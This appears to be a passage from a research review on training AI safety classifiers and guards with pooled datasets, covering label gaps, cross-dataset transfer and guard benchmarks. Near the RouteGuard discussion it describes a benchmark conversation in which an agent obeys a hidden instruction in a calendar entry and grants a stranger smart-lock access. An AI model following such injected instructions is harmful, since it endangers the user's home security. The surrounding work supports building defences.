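An item can violate several categories, but many datasets record only one. *PolicyMem* (2026) gives the average number of violated categories per unsafe item as 1.60 in Aegis 2.0, 1.68 in BeaverTails and 2.02 in PKU-SafeRLHF. WildGuardMix and BingoGuard record one category per unsafe item. If their unsafe items violate as many categories as those in the other three datasets, roughly 40–50% of the correct category labels are missing. Unsafe items often have no category label. In the training data for *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a guard against prompt injection and jailbreaks, only 18.2% of 192,464 unsafe items have one.

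A missing label does damage only when someone treats it as a "no". Ovalle and colleagues give fraud and illegal activities as an example of categories that often occur together. An annotator might label a request for help selling forged concert tickets only as fraud. A classifier with 14 outputs needs 14 training targets, and the simplest way to convert this label into targets is to set fraud to 1 and the other 13, including illegal activities, to 0.

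Suppose the classifier has learned from other examples to reasonably give this request a score of s = 0.8 for illegal activities. With a target of 0, the usual loss is −ln(1 − s), or 1.61. With a target of 1, it would be −ln(s), or 0.22. The pull on the raw score, before it is converted to a value between 0 and 1, equals the target minus s, so it is −0.8 when it should be +0.2. The classifier uses the same weights to score requests about selling stolen goods, so it becomes less likely to flag those too. Recall on illegal activities falls even though the annotator's fraud label was correct.

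Giving each item a single label also lowers a classifier's scores for rare categories. If 100 of 10,000 harmful items belong to a category, the other 9,900 all become negatives for it.

Ovalle and colleagues changed the conversion. Safe items still count as negatives in all 14 categories. A harmful item counts as a positive in its labelled categories and as a negative in at most one other, which they call a "far zero". That category must be unrelated to the labelled ones; two categories are related if items often violate both. For example, the forged-ticket request might be a negative for biological weapons. They mask every other category, leaving it out of a harmful item's loss, and they never give a category more far zeros than positives.

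The harassment dataset contains some threats labelled only as harassment, and many insults that aren't threats. Because harassment and threats are related, masking would stop the unlabelled threats from counting as negatives for the threats classifier. But it would also exclude the insults, which the classifier has to learn to pass. The company would have to teach it to pass insults with its own permitted messages, or relabel some of the insults as non-threats.

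Ovalle and colleagues don't report a comparison of otherwise identical models trained with and without the far zeros and masking. The good overall results of Iris Content Guard could therefore come from its other training data or from the larger model whose scores it was trained to imitate. Across all harmful requests, the score for the correct category crossed the cutoff 75.3% of the time, and at least one of the 14 scores did so 78.6% of the time. The gap was wider for illegal activities (66.4% and 76.4%) and sexual content (74.0% and 86.5%), which overlap with fraud and sex crimes. Overlapping categories are still hard to separate, and we can't tell whether ordinary negatives would have made them harder to separate.

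To use this method, a team has to decide which categories are related. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) calculated the correlations among the 19 harm categories in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, an older dataset of 265,000 question-and-answer pairs. Economic crime and white-collar crime had a correlation of 0.55. If the two were equally common, at least 55% of the items in either category also belonged to the other, so when an item has one of these labels, treating a missing label for the other as a "no" would be wrong more often than right. They also found clear associations between insulting and discriminatory behaviour and between privacy violations and cybercrime.

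Most other pairs had low or negative correlations, which Ji and colleagues interpret as a sign that the categories are distinct. But language models wrote most of their prompts, one category at a time, which probably kept the overlap low. Real conversations may mix harms more often. The correlations also measure overlap under a single policy, so they can't show whether "fraud" in one dataset means the same as "fraud" in another.

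### A third label for disputed items

Some teams label the disputed items as disputed. Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers, has three labels: safe, unsafe and "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on which the policies of different applications may differ. Human annotators and synthetic data had supplied few such items, so the Qwen Team used models to find them. It split its training data in half and trained two models on one half, changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples to make one model strict and the other loose. Both then labelled the other half, and items on which they differed became controversial. The team repeated this with the halves swapped. (The report contradicts itself on the ratios. It first says that more safe examples make a model more permissive, then assigns the extra safe examples to the strict model.)

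The strict and loose models stand in for strict and loose policies that nobody wrote down. Both models learned from the same labels, with different base rates. The method can find items near the cutoff, like those between 0.4 and 0.6 in the two-cutoff example. It is unlikely to find a conflict over scope, such as whether copyright counts at all, because nothing in their training would make the two models differ on it.

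At deployment, a team can count controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The effect on F1 for the 4-billion-parameter model shows how far apart the benchmarks are:

| Prompt benchmark | Trained without the third label | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |

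Switching from strict to loose mode lowers the same model's score by about 16 points on Aegis and raises it by about 12 on OpenAI's benchmark, so no single cutoff would suit both. The Qwen Team notes that on most benchmarks the better of the two modes beats the model trained without the third label. That comparison favors the three-label model, because choosing the better mode for each benchmark requires that benchmark's labels, and the two-label model had no separately tuned threshold.

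Even this experiment doesn't measure what conflicting labels do to a classifier, since both versions trained on data that contained the disputed items. A team can use an audit to estimate how much of its borrowed data contradicts the new policy, and in which direction. It can't use the audit to predict how far the decision boundary will move, because that also depends on how the team weights the source data. Removing the conflict doesn't guarantee that pooling will work either. Mo and colleagues relabelled all of GuardZoo under one taxonomy, and their specialist models still beat the pooled model in most comparisons.

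## Experiments with hate-speech and abuse classifiers

Researchers were testing how hate-speech classifiers transfer between datasets years before language-model guards existed. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2023 and use small models, such as the 110-million-parameter language model BERT, on posts from Twitter, Wikipedia and similar sites. They usually measure zero-shot transfer, in which a classifier trained on dataset A is tested on dataset B without having seen any training examples from B. Far fewer experiments measure whether training on A and B together beats training on B alone, which is what a team that borrows data needs to know. Dataset A can do badly in zero-shot transfer and still help when combined with B.

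### How far scores fall on a new dataset

*Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviewed the early work. In a 2019 experiment by Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck, BERT classifiers trained on one of four datasets lost 2 to 30 points of macro-F1 when tested on another. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hateful content and for everything else. Two other groups found drops of about 30 points with older kinds of neural network.

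Part of the drop occurs because the original scores were too high. One leading model used features computed from the training and test data together. Another study duplicated rare examples before splitting the data, which inflated its F1. In one popular Twitter dataset, two users wrote 65% of the hate speech, and their tweets appear in both the training and test sets, so a classifier can do well by recognising those users' writing styles.

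Different labelling rules also contribute. The guidelines for that dataset count a tweet as hateful if it uses a racist or sexist slur, while under another dataset's guidelines no word is enough by itself, however offensive.

Recent work still finds large drops in performance when a classifier is tested on a different harm category. Gajewska (2026), in *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media*, trained a Polish BERT on 800 posts labelled for harmful content in general. It scored a macro-F1 of 0.875 on similar posts and 0.568 on comments labelled for misogyny. The same model trained on 693 of the misogyny comments scored 0.753, so the task was learnable. Gajewska didn't train on both datasets together, so her results can't show whether adding the general data would have improved the misogyny classifier. Using a larger model seems to help. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM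 Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025), larger models did better on datasets they had not trained on.

### Hate toward one group and hate toward another

When a classifier trained on one dataset does worse on another, the drop is hard to explain because datasets differ in so many ways. Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, tried to isolate one difference, the group targeted. They built ten collections of English posts, each with hate toward one group, such as women, Jews or Asian people. Every collection took equal amounts of hate from the same four datasets, and 30% of its posts were hateful. They trained a small BERT variant on each collection five times and tested it on all ten.

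F1 on hateful posts often fell from over 70% on the group used in training to below 40% on another group. If 30% of posts were hateful, flagging every post would score 46%. If precision had stayed at 70%, an F1 of 40% would mean a recall of 28%. A likely explanation is that a classifier trained on one group may never have seen the words that mark hate toward another. Yoder and colleagues found that the words most typical of each collection were mainly names and slurs for the targeted group, along with references to its history and to stereotypes about it. For example, "bathroom" was typical of hate toward LGBTQ+ people, and "bomb" of hate toward Muslims and Arabs.

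The drops were smaller between groups in the same demographic category, and even classifiers trained on small collections did well there. Yoder and colleagues then merged the posts into three larger collections, for race and ethnicity, religion, and gender and sexuality. When classifiers trained on one category were tested on another, F1 sometimes fell by almost half. Classifiers trained on race or religion did particularly badly on gender and sexuality. Transfer between race and religion was better, perhaps because a lot of hate speech treats groups such as Muslims and Arabs as one.

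Some theorists argue that hate toward socially dominant groups is a different kind of speech from hate toward marginalised groups. Yoder and colleagues therefore compared hate toward white people, men and Christians with hate toward marginalised groups. Scores fell less between these two types of hate than between demographic categories, especially for the classifier trained on hate toward marginalised groups. That classifier also had 21 times as much training data as the other.

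They also ran an experiment closer to the question of borrowing, which tested whether removing hate toward dominant groups improves a classifier, as it should if that hate is noise. In seven datasets, they replaced these posts with others, keeping the size and the share of hate constant. As a control, they did the same with hate toward non-dominant groups that were about as common in the data. Removing hate toward dominant groups significantly improved results on two of the seven datasets. Removing hate toward the control groups also improved results on two, and worsened them on one. Without the control, the first result might have looked like evidence of negative transfer. The improvements are also hard to interpret, because cross-validation on the altered datasets changes the test posts as well as the training posts, and less varied posts may be easier to classify.

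### Topics that carry over

A source dataset can also contain harmless content that is useless or misleading elsewhere. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, trained BERT on 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, labelled toxic or normal, and tested it on tweets. The model detected 94% of tweets labelled abusive, 62% of those labelled hateful, 35% of the racist ones and 26% of the sexist ones. It correctly classified 96% of normal tweets. Wikipedia's definition of toxicity broadly covers rude and aggressive comments, so it is closest to the "abusive" label. The overall F1 score of about 0.90 does not show how poorly the model detected racism and sexism.

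An algorithm sorted the comments into 20 topics by their vocabulary, and Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko then grouped the topics by hand. General conversation made up 26% of the comments, and topics associated with insults or identity groups made up 20%. The other 54% were about Wikipedia itself, such as its editing, sources and copyright.

A classifier trained only on comments about Wikipedia's business caught more of the offensive tweets but wrongly flagged many normal ones. Its examples of normal text were nearly all about editing an encyclopedia, so they didn't resemble ordinary conversation. Removing the normal comments of this kind from the full training set raised recall by two to five percentage points on the four kinds of offensive tweet, and raised the share of normal tweets left unflagged from 96% to 97%. Removing all comments on these topics, including toxic ones, helped slightly on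 most classes but lowered recall on racist tweets from 35% to 32%. The score on Wikipedia comments stayed at 0.89 in both cases.

Raising the proportion of normal comments in the training set made the classifier flag fewer comments of both kinds, which lowered both recall and false positives. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 30,000 comments at a fixed ratio of toxic to normal comments changed almost nothing. A company with 50,000 borrowed items might therefore gain more from checking the topics of the harmless ones than from adding another 50,000. Sorting by topic needs no labels, so the company could do it before paying annotators.

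### Why a source that transfers badly can still help

Suppose that 30% of threats contain general phrases such as "you'll be sorry", and that the rest use wording specific to threats. A classifier trained only on harassment may learn the general phrases and miss everything else, giving it a recall of about 30% on threats. A classifier trained on both harassment and threats can learn the specific wording from the threats and get a better estimate of the general phrases from both datasets. Zero-shot transfer measures how well a classifier performs when trained only on the source data, while transfer gain measures how much adding the source data to the target data improves performance. Adding the source data may therefore help even when it lacks most of what the classifier needs to learn.

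Pooling can also hurt when transfer looks good. In the two-cutoff example, a classifier trained only on the source data scores an F1 of 0.8 on the target, but pooling the source and target data lowers a nearly perfect target classifier to the same score.

A recent experiment provides both measurements for the same tasks. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, combined 36 English datasets on hate speech and related abuse, about 650,000 examples, and used them to train a language model with 4 billion parameters. Each example included a question for its task, such as whether to classify the text as hateful. They compared this model with ones trained on a single dataset, and with ones trained on everything except the dataset under test. Five of the 17 test tasks show the range of outcomes:

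| Task | Other datasets only | Target dataset only | All datasets | Transfer gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HatEval19-B | 29.3 | 77.8 | 80.0 | +2.2 |
| AMI18-B | 42.1 | 64.3 | 73.4 | +9.1 |
| OffensEval20-A | 88.8 | 90.6 | 92.8 | +2.2 |
| EDOS-A | 76.0 | 85.0 | 83.7 | −1.3 |
| HASOC19-A | 70.3 | 79.0 | 76.7 | −2.3 |

On HatEval19-B, a set of follow-up questions about hateful tweets, the other datasets were nearly useless by themselves but improved the classifier when added to the target data. On EDOS-A, a test for sexism, they transferred fairly well by themselves but lowered the score when added. Across all 17 tasks, training on the borrowed data alone did worse than training on the target data alone on 14, but adding the borrowed data to the target data improved results on 11 of those 14. The average gain was 2.3 points. The questions identified the task, which makes this a more favourable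 way to pool data than merging everything under one label.

*PersonaHate* (2026), a collection of machine-written hate speech, gives a similar result for the identity groups that Yoder and colleagues studied. The experiment tested a small language model on the 12 groups where the model had done worst without training. Training on about 2,000 examples for one group gave an average F1 of 55.6 on that group. Training on 67,000 examples covering 34 groups gave 79.9, and all 12 groups improved. The larger set had 33 times as much data, so the comparison can't separate the effects of variety and volume, but borrowing data normally increases both. The experiment favoured pooling because the same labelling procedure covered every group, which rules out most label conflicts, and because 2,000 examples may have been too few to teach such a small model the basic task.

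### The case for combining datasets

The best-known argument for pooling older hate-speech data comes from Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*. They gathered 83,230 English tweets from 13 datasets, reduced the labels to hate and not-hate, and trained four language models about the size of BERT, each on single datasets and on all of them combined. To test whether the benefit came only from having more data, they also trained on a mixture no larger than the best single dataset. The scores below are macro-F1 averaged over 12 test sets, and the last column is recalculated from their results.

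| Model | All data | Small mixture | Best single dataset | Mixture's lead | Lead without DEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 70.1 | 68.6 | 58.3 | +10.3 | +7.5 |
| BERT | 67.9 | 61.4 | 57.2 | +4.2 | +1.9 |
| TimeLMs | 70.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | +3.0 | −0.3 |
| RoBERTa | 69.7 | 62.8 | 60.1 | +2.7 | −0.3 |

Every model performed best, by a wide margin, when trained on the full pool, and the small mixture also beat the best single dataset every time. This is good evidence for combining datasets when a team wants one classifier for many kinds of hate speech and can't tell which kind it will encounter.

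The evidence that variety helps at equal size depends heavily on DEAP, a dataset on prejudice against East Asians during the COVID-19 pandemic. The best single-dataset models scored 10 to 20 on it, while the mixtures, which contained some DEAP tweets, scored about 50. Without DEAP, the mixtures' lead disappears for two of the four models. The mixtures also had equal numbers of hateful and other tweets, unlike the single datasets, so class balance may explain some of the remaining lead.

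These averages cover 12 test sets, most of them unfamiliar to a model trained on only one dataset. The company with the threats policy has a single target, so it needs to know the transfer gain on that target, and pooling sometimes lowered scores on individual datasets considerably. BERT scored 73.5 on HTPO, a set of tweets about the 2020 US presidential candidates, after training on HTPO alone, but 60.5 after training on all the datasets, a transfer gain of −13. BERTweet fell from about 87 to 82.4 on a sexism dataset. HTPO makes up only about 4% of the pooled data, and it concerns hate toward politicians, while most of the other datasets cover hate toward groups such as women or immigrants. A label conflict seems likely, but Antypas and Camacho-Collados didn't test for one.

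Giving each dataset its own output head may prevent some of this damage. Yin and Zubiaga describe a 2018 experiment by Waseem, Thorne and Bingel that trained a shared model with separate heads for two hate-speech datasets. It performed as well as models trained on single datasets and clearly better than one trained on the merged data.

### When the largest source dominates

In *Beyond Toxic*, Korotkova and Chung (2023) asked whether public toxicity data could be used to train a classifier for brand safety, which means keeping advertisements away from unsuitable content. They tested on a private collection of 37,352 video captions. The brand-safety policy covers hate speech and obscenity, but also crime, drugs, spam and other subjects that are mostly missing from toxicity datasets.

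The best single source, a set of Wikipedia comments, gave an F1 of 0.253. Pooling it with two other datasets lowered this to 0.162. One of those two, a set of 1.8 million news comments, made up 91% of the pooled data and gave only 0.135 by itself, so the pooled classifier learned mostly from the worst source. All these scores are poor, since flagging every caption would have scored 0.30 (about 17% of the captions were violations).

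Korotkova and Chung then sampled the training data so that every dataset and both labels had equal weight. This raised F1 from 0.162 to 0.203, still below the best single source. On a subset whose only violations were hate speech and obscenity, the same change lowered F1 from 0.273 to 0.223. The best weights therefore depended on which part of the policy the test covered. They had no brand-safety captions to train on, so these results show how to choose among sources for a target without labels, but not what the sources would add to a labelled target set.

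A newer study of 14 languages does include target data in training. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each language's hate-speech dataset separately, then on all of them together. Pooling raised macro-F1 by five points for Spanish and four for German, but lowered it by 16 for Persian and Malay, 13 for Bengali and 12 for Hindi. Negative transfer can evidently occur in models much larger than BERT.

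On Persian, the model scored 80 when trained on Persian data alone and almost as well, 79, when trained on Indonesian data alone. With all 14 languages, it scored 64. Persian made up only about 2% of that training data, but its small share doesn't explain the whole loss. In a second run, every language supplied 2,000 examples, which left the amount of Persian data almost unchanged, and the model still scored only 67. Adding just Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian to the Persian data raised the score to 83.

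Bokaei and colleagues formed such groups for all 14 languages by finding sets that transferred well to each other. Training within the groups improved scores by zero to six points. They chose the groups using scores on the same test sets, so these gains may be somewhat inflated. The datasets also differ in platform, period and labelling, and the harm from pooling may come from those differences as much as from language.

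Other mixtures of languages have not caused this damage. In *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*, Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) trained BERT on 16 pooled datasets in English, German, Spanish and Vietnamese. The English average stayed at 86.6, and the German and Spanish averages were each about two points higher than with training on one language. In another experiment, they added 46,000 web texts labelled by a language model to a pool of seven datasets. The English average rose from 74.6 to 83.1 and the German average fell from 68.3 to 64.8, so an overall score would have improved despite the loss in German.

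### Making borrowed data look like the target

Markov and colleagues tried to make public data more useful for training OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier. Models trained on public datasets did badly on the company's own traffic, which contained much longer texts than the tweets and Wikipedia comments in those datasets. Besides adjusting the mix of training data, they used domain-adversarial training. This adds a small second network, called a critic, which is trained to predict from the model's representation whether a text is public or from the company's traffic. The shared layers are trained both to support correct labels and to make the critic fail. This makes features that only identify a text's origin, such as its length, less useful. The method needs texts from the target traffic but no labels for them. It helped most when the company had no labelled traffic, and the benefit shrank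 once such labels were available.

Adversarial training addresses differences in content, which correspond to D in the Ben-David bound. It can't resolve a label conflict, and different base rates limit the accuracy it can achieve. Suppose half the source messages are threats but only 1% of the target messages are, and the training succeeds completely, so that the two sets have the same distribution in the model's representation. Any classifier that uses this representation must then flag the same share q of both sets. Its error rate is at least |0.5 − q| on the source and |q − 0.01| on the target, so the two error rates add up to at least 49%. The company can avoid this limit by resampling the source messages to match the base rate in its own traffic before training the critic.

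## Experiments with language-model guards

Most of the hate-speech classifiers covered one broad kind of harm. A guard built on a language model usually has to cover many kinds, from self-harm to cyberattacks, and its developers train it on a mixture of datasets. NVIDIA used six types of source for *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026).

Experiments on guards rarely measure transfer gain directly, so a score can fall for reasons other than negative transfer.

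### A higher average with seven falls

Wang, Lin and colleagues at Microsoft ran one of the broader tests in *STAND-Guard* (2024). They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small general-purpose language model, on 20 yes/no moderation tasks: 14 harm categories from the public BeaverTails dataset, one general safety task from a related dataset, and five tasks from private business data. Every example included a written guideline defining the harm. They then tested the guard on 38 English yes/no tasks it hadn't trained on.

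The mean F1 on those tasks rose from 0.400 to 0.577. Scores improved on 29 tasks, stayed the same on two and fell on seven. The table lists those seven, followed by two tasks from Jigsaw (a collection of Wikipedia comments) that cover some of the same harms. The third column gives the F1 that a guard would get by flagging every item.

| Test | Harmful items | Flagging everything | Before training | After training |
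|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, obscenity | 49.9% | 0.67 | 0.609 | 0.179 |
| Civil Comments, sexually explicit | 50.2% | 0.67 | 0.483 | 0.134 |
| Civil Comments, threat | 50.1% | 0.67 | 0.454 | 0.163 |
| Civil Comments, severe toxicity | 49.9% | 0.67 | 0.582 | 0.530 |
| SBIC, sexually offensive | 50.0% | 0.67 | 0.689 | 0.195 |
| HateEval, hate | 41.8% | 0.59 | 0.639 | 0.462 |
| Reddit, rule violations | 50.2% | 0.67 | 0.159 | 0.126 |
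| Jigsaw, obscene | 5.8% | 0.11 | 0.084 | 0.512 |
| Jigsaw, threat | 0.3% | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.300 |

Training on other harms may not have damaged the model's ability to recognise obscenity and threats. In the seven tests, 42% to 50% of the items are harmful, while in all but one of the training tasks the share was between 0.7% and 25.5%. A model that learns from such data to flag rarely will miss many violations when about half the items are harmful.

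The untouched model also had little ability to lose. On Jigsaw, its F1 for threats was 0.006, the same as flagging every comment would give. When violations are this rare, flagging comments at random gives about the same F1, so Mistral-7B apparently did no better than chance at separating threats from other comments there. Its F1 for threats on Civil Comments was much higher, at 0.454, but flagging 42% of the comments at random would give the same score.

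A guard that flags fewer comments would produce both the falls in F1 on Civil Comments and the gains on Jigsaw. Only 0.3% of the Jigsaw comments are threats, so flagging fewer mainly removes false alarms, which raises F1. It lowers F1 on Civil Comments because half the comments there are threats, and many correct flags are lost too.

This can't be the whole explanation. If at least half of the trained guard's flags for obscenity on Civil Comments were correct, its F1 of 0.179 means that it caught only about 10% of the obscene comments. Its F1 of 0.512 on Jigsaw requires a recall (the share of violations caught) of at least 34%. Recall doesn't depend on how common violations are, so the datasets probably also differ in what they count as obscene or in how explicit the obscene comments are. Scores for insults and general toxicity also rose on Civil Comments, although those tests are evenly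 split too. The guard seems to have become less likely to flag specific harms.

Wang and colleagues report precision and recall for only a few tests. On Korean hate speech, the guard, trained only on English, had a precision of 97.8% and a recall of 13.7%. When they added ten labelled examples to the prompt, chosen for their relevance to each comment, recall rose to 68.6% and precision fell only to 91.3%. A guard that flags too rarely would be expected to improve in this way, but the examples also gave it new information about the labelling rule.

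A monitor that catches 10% of threats has failed, whatever the cause. Lowering the threshold would fix this only if the guard still ranks threats above harmless messages. Wang and colleagues report no ranking scores for the seven tests, so we can't tell from their results whether the guard does this.

### How harmless training examples change the threshold

Changing only a guard's decision threshold can have a large effect on its score. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a guard with 86 million parameters trained on ToxicChat. It caught 89.5% of the harmful prompts in the test, but only 54% of its flags were correct, for an F1 of about 67%. Choosing a new threshold on a separate set of labelled prompts raised F1 to 75% without retraining. This gain is larger than most differences between guards that papers present as improvements.

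The harmless examples in a training set can affect the threshold as much as the harmful ones. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes several versions of a guard trained on the same 450 harmful requests. In one version, the only harmless examples were safe requests that contained a harm word. This version gave scores near 1 to between 7% and 11% of ordinary harmless prompts. The threshold rose to 0.9995, and recall fell to 40%. Adding ordinary prompts to the training set largely fixed the problem.

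In an earlier run, the same researchers took the ordinary harmless training prompts from one chat dataset, OpenAssistant, and set the threshold using prompts from another, WildChat. Every version of the guard had a threshold above 0.99, and one performed worse than the guard had before training. The harmful examples contributed little to these results. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko saw a similar effect from the harmless comments in their Wikipedia data.

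### Leaving one source out

Removing a source from the mixture comes closer to measuring its transfer gain. When Wang and colleagues retrained their guard without the data on hate and offensive language, its mean F1 on 19 tasks from the training datasets fell from 0.680 to 0.647. The loss extended beyond hate speech. On the private tests, F1 fell from 0.827 to 0.729 for hate and from 0.802 to 0.671 for sexual content.

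Five tasks scored higher without the hate data, which would be negative transfer if the differences were real. Four of the gains were under 0.01. Child abuse rose from 0.815 to 0.857, but only about 27 of the 3,021 test items involved it, so two more correctly flagged conversations could account for the whole gain. With five false alarms, a guard that catches 22 of 27 cases scores 0.815, and one that catches 24 scores 0.857.

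The guard trained without the private business data scored 0.089 on terrorism and organised crime, against 0.191 for the untouched Mistral-7B, even though it had trained on 10,000 items for that category. On misinformation it caught none of the roughly 76 violations in the test. Violations made up only 1.1% and 2.3% of the training items for these two categories, so the guard may have learned to answer "no" almost every time. Adding the private data raised the scores to 0.196 and 0.082. The private data covered neither category, but a larger share of its items were violations (10% to 19%), which may have made the guard more likely to flag items. If so, borrowing helped these categories mainly by changing the guard's operating point.

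*ExpGuard* (2026) presents a guard for specialised domains and reports a similar experiment with three components of its training data. Removing the domain-specific component lowered F1 for prompts on the guard's own specialised test from 93.3% to 85.3%. It also slightly lowered scores on public benchmarks, so the specialised data helped with general content too. Removing the prompts collected "in the wild" lowered F1 from 85.7% to 84.1% on the public benchmarks but only from 93.3% to 93.2% on the specialised test, so the general data had almost no effect on specialised performance.

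The developers of the lightweight guard removed harm categories instead of datasets. They trained it on WildGuardMix with and without four randomly chosen topics, and tested it on those topics:

| Topic | F1 with the topic in training | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Disinformation campaigns | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
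| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

For three of the topics, data on other harms substituted almost perfectly for data on the topic itself. It substituted less well for copyright, probably because a request to reproduce a book has little in common with a request for a weapon. The guard only had to label a prompt safe or unsafe, which is easier than naming the violated category. WildGuardMix assigns these topics to unsafe prompts, so the scores may reflect recall alone. In that case, an F1 of 62.2 corresponds to catching about 45% of the copyright violations, and a guard that flagged everything would score 100. The result shows how well a general notion of harm transfers, but not whether the same guard would wrongly flag content that a narrow policy allows, such as an insult under the threats policy.

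In these experiments, the researchers removed data without replacing it, so a lower score may be due to the missing category or to the smaller training set. Yoder and colleagues avoided this problem in their hate-speech experiment by replacing the posts they removed.

### Five specialists and a router

If different harms need different decision boundaries, a team could train a separate guard for each. Mo and colleagues tested this with RouteGuard, which consists of a router and five specialist guards. The router flags the domains in which a conversation may contain a violation, such as agent safety and cybersecurity. The specialists for those domains then identify the specific categories violated, and the system combines their results. If the router flags no domain, the conversation passes.

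Label conflicts should have little effect, because all the training data came from GuardZoo. The table compares specialists with shared guards that Mo and colleagues trained on every domain. Sizes are in billions of parameters, and scores are F1 averaged over the categories in each domain.

| Domain | Specialist, 0.6B | Shared, 0.6B | Specialist, 8B | Shared, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.37 | 80.64 | 93.62 | 83.12 |
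| Cybersecurity | 83.68 | 80.62 | 83.66 | 81.37 |
| Physical harm | 78.63 | 73.12 | 80.29 | 78.34 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.53 | 82.58 | 83.31 | 82.80 |
| Social risks | 70.66 | 68.94 | 71.82 | 74.23 |

As the models grow, the specialists' lead in physical harm shrinks from 5.5 points to 2, and in social risks the specialist falls behind the shared guard. A larger shared model may be better able to learn several decision boundaries at once. The social-risks domain combines hate speech, sexual content, misinformation and political controversy, and the larger shared guard may benefit from training on other harms as well. In agent safety, however, the specialist still leads by more than ten points at 8B.

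These comparisons don't isolate the effect of borrowed data. Mo and colleagues trained each specialist to answer "none" both for safe conversations and for violations in other domains, so a specialist can also learn from other domains' data as negative examples. The specialists' shorter lists of categories may also help them. The agent-safety specialist answers a single yes/no question, while the shared guard covers 15 categories.

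In one GuardZoo conversation, a user asks an AI agent to look up a doctor's appointment. The calendar entry contains a hidden instruction to give a stranger permanent access to a smart lock, and the agent follows it. The correct labels are agent safety, cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour. A shared guard that lists only "cyberattack" has detected the danger but is still scored as missing an agent-safety violation. Some of the 14-point gap at 0.6B may come from such incomplete lists.

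The scoring may also favour specialists. Mo and colleagues calculate category F1 only on unsafe conversations, so flagging harmless agent activity does not lower a specialist's score. The domain scores also seem to come from an easier test than the overall scores. The 8B shared guard's domain scores average about 78 when weighted by the number of categories in each domain, but its overall category score is 70.54. This would happen if the domain tests left out violations from other domains. Flagging too broadly would then lower a specialist's score much less.

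Most of the advantage disappears when the whole system runs together. RouteGuard with an 8B router and five 0.6B specialists reached an average category F1 of 70.99, against 70.54 for the best shared guard. Random variation between training runs could easily account for the 0.45 gap. The two systems distinguished safe from unsafe conversations with 89.19% and 88.99% accuracy, respectively.

The six models in the smallest version of RouteGuard, including its 0.6B router, have 3.6 billion parameters in total. This version scored 67.76, compared with 62.65 for a single 0.6B guard. But a single 4B guard scored 69.93, and a 2B guard from another model family scored 69.37. A team with a fixed amount of memory would have done better with one shared guard, though RouteGuard needs less computation when most traffic bypasses the specialists.

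A system with good specialists can still perform poorly, partly because a specialist can't flag a conversation that the router fails to send it. When Mo and colleagues tried four conventional routing methods with the same specialists, the average category F1 dropped to between 48.55 and 58.96.

As a control, they replaced the specialists with five 0.6B guards trained on all the categories, differing only in random seed, and trained a router to choose among them. With a 0.6B router selecting two guards per conversation, this system slightly outperformed RouteGuard. Having several models is therefore enough to explain RouteGuard's five-point lead over a single 0.6B guard, even if the harms don't interfere with each other. With a 4B router, RouteGuard improved to 70.24, while the control gained little. This is the best evidence in the paper that specialisation itself helps, but the benefit depends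 on a good router.

Specialists may be more useful when traffic differs from the training data. Mo and colleagues held out ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation data from training and used them as a second test. RouteGuard's average category F1 was 31.01 with a 4B router, while four fine-tuned shared guards scored between 19.23 and 28.93. All of these scores are low. The conventional routers used the same specialists and scored between 16.97 and 26.23, so specialisation alone didn't produce RouteGuard's lead here either.

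Specialising in a format can reduce a guard's performance more than specialising in a type of harm. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested guards on records of AI agents' actions and on two benchmarks with custom policies. PolicyGuard-4B, which specialises in policy violations, had an F1 of 87.59 on the benchmark made for that task and 7.05 on the agent records. UniGuard, which has only 0.6 billion parameters and was trained on 1,000 safety cases rewritten as prompts, responses, conversations and agent logs, scored 64.78 and 66.40 on the same two tests. The guards differ in much more than specialisation, but a team that relies on a specialist needs to know which inputs it can handle.

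### What happens to older categories

Adding a category can also damage the categories a guard already covers. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared successive versions of Meta's Llama Guard on 23 categories drawn from Instagram's rules. The average F1 rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth. Misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692 and cybersecurity from 0.472 to 0.797. Hate speech peaked at 0.777 in the third version and fell to 0.734 in the fourth, and harassment showed only modest or inconsistent gains.

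Kang and colleagues conclude that newer guards cover more risks without always improving on common ones. Their own results for other domains are less favourable to the newer versions:

| Test domain | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, messaging | 49.7 | 61.2 | 62.1 |
| Human resources, service companies | 52.5 | 27.4 | 36.3 |
| EU AI Act | 47.8 | 37.0 | 5.3 |
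| GDPR (EU data protection law) | 64.4 | 32.7 | 6.0 |

On the GDPR test, recall fell from 60.2% to 3.4%. These falls are far larger than the one on hate speech, but they don't show that adding new training data caused forgetting, because the versions differ in base model, size and harm categories as well as training data. If Meta's policy doesn't cover most breaches of data protection law, a guard that stops flagging them may match that policy more closely. The update would still be a serious loss for a team that uses Llama Guard to enforce its own policy.

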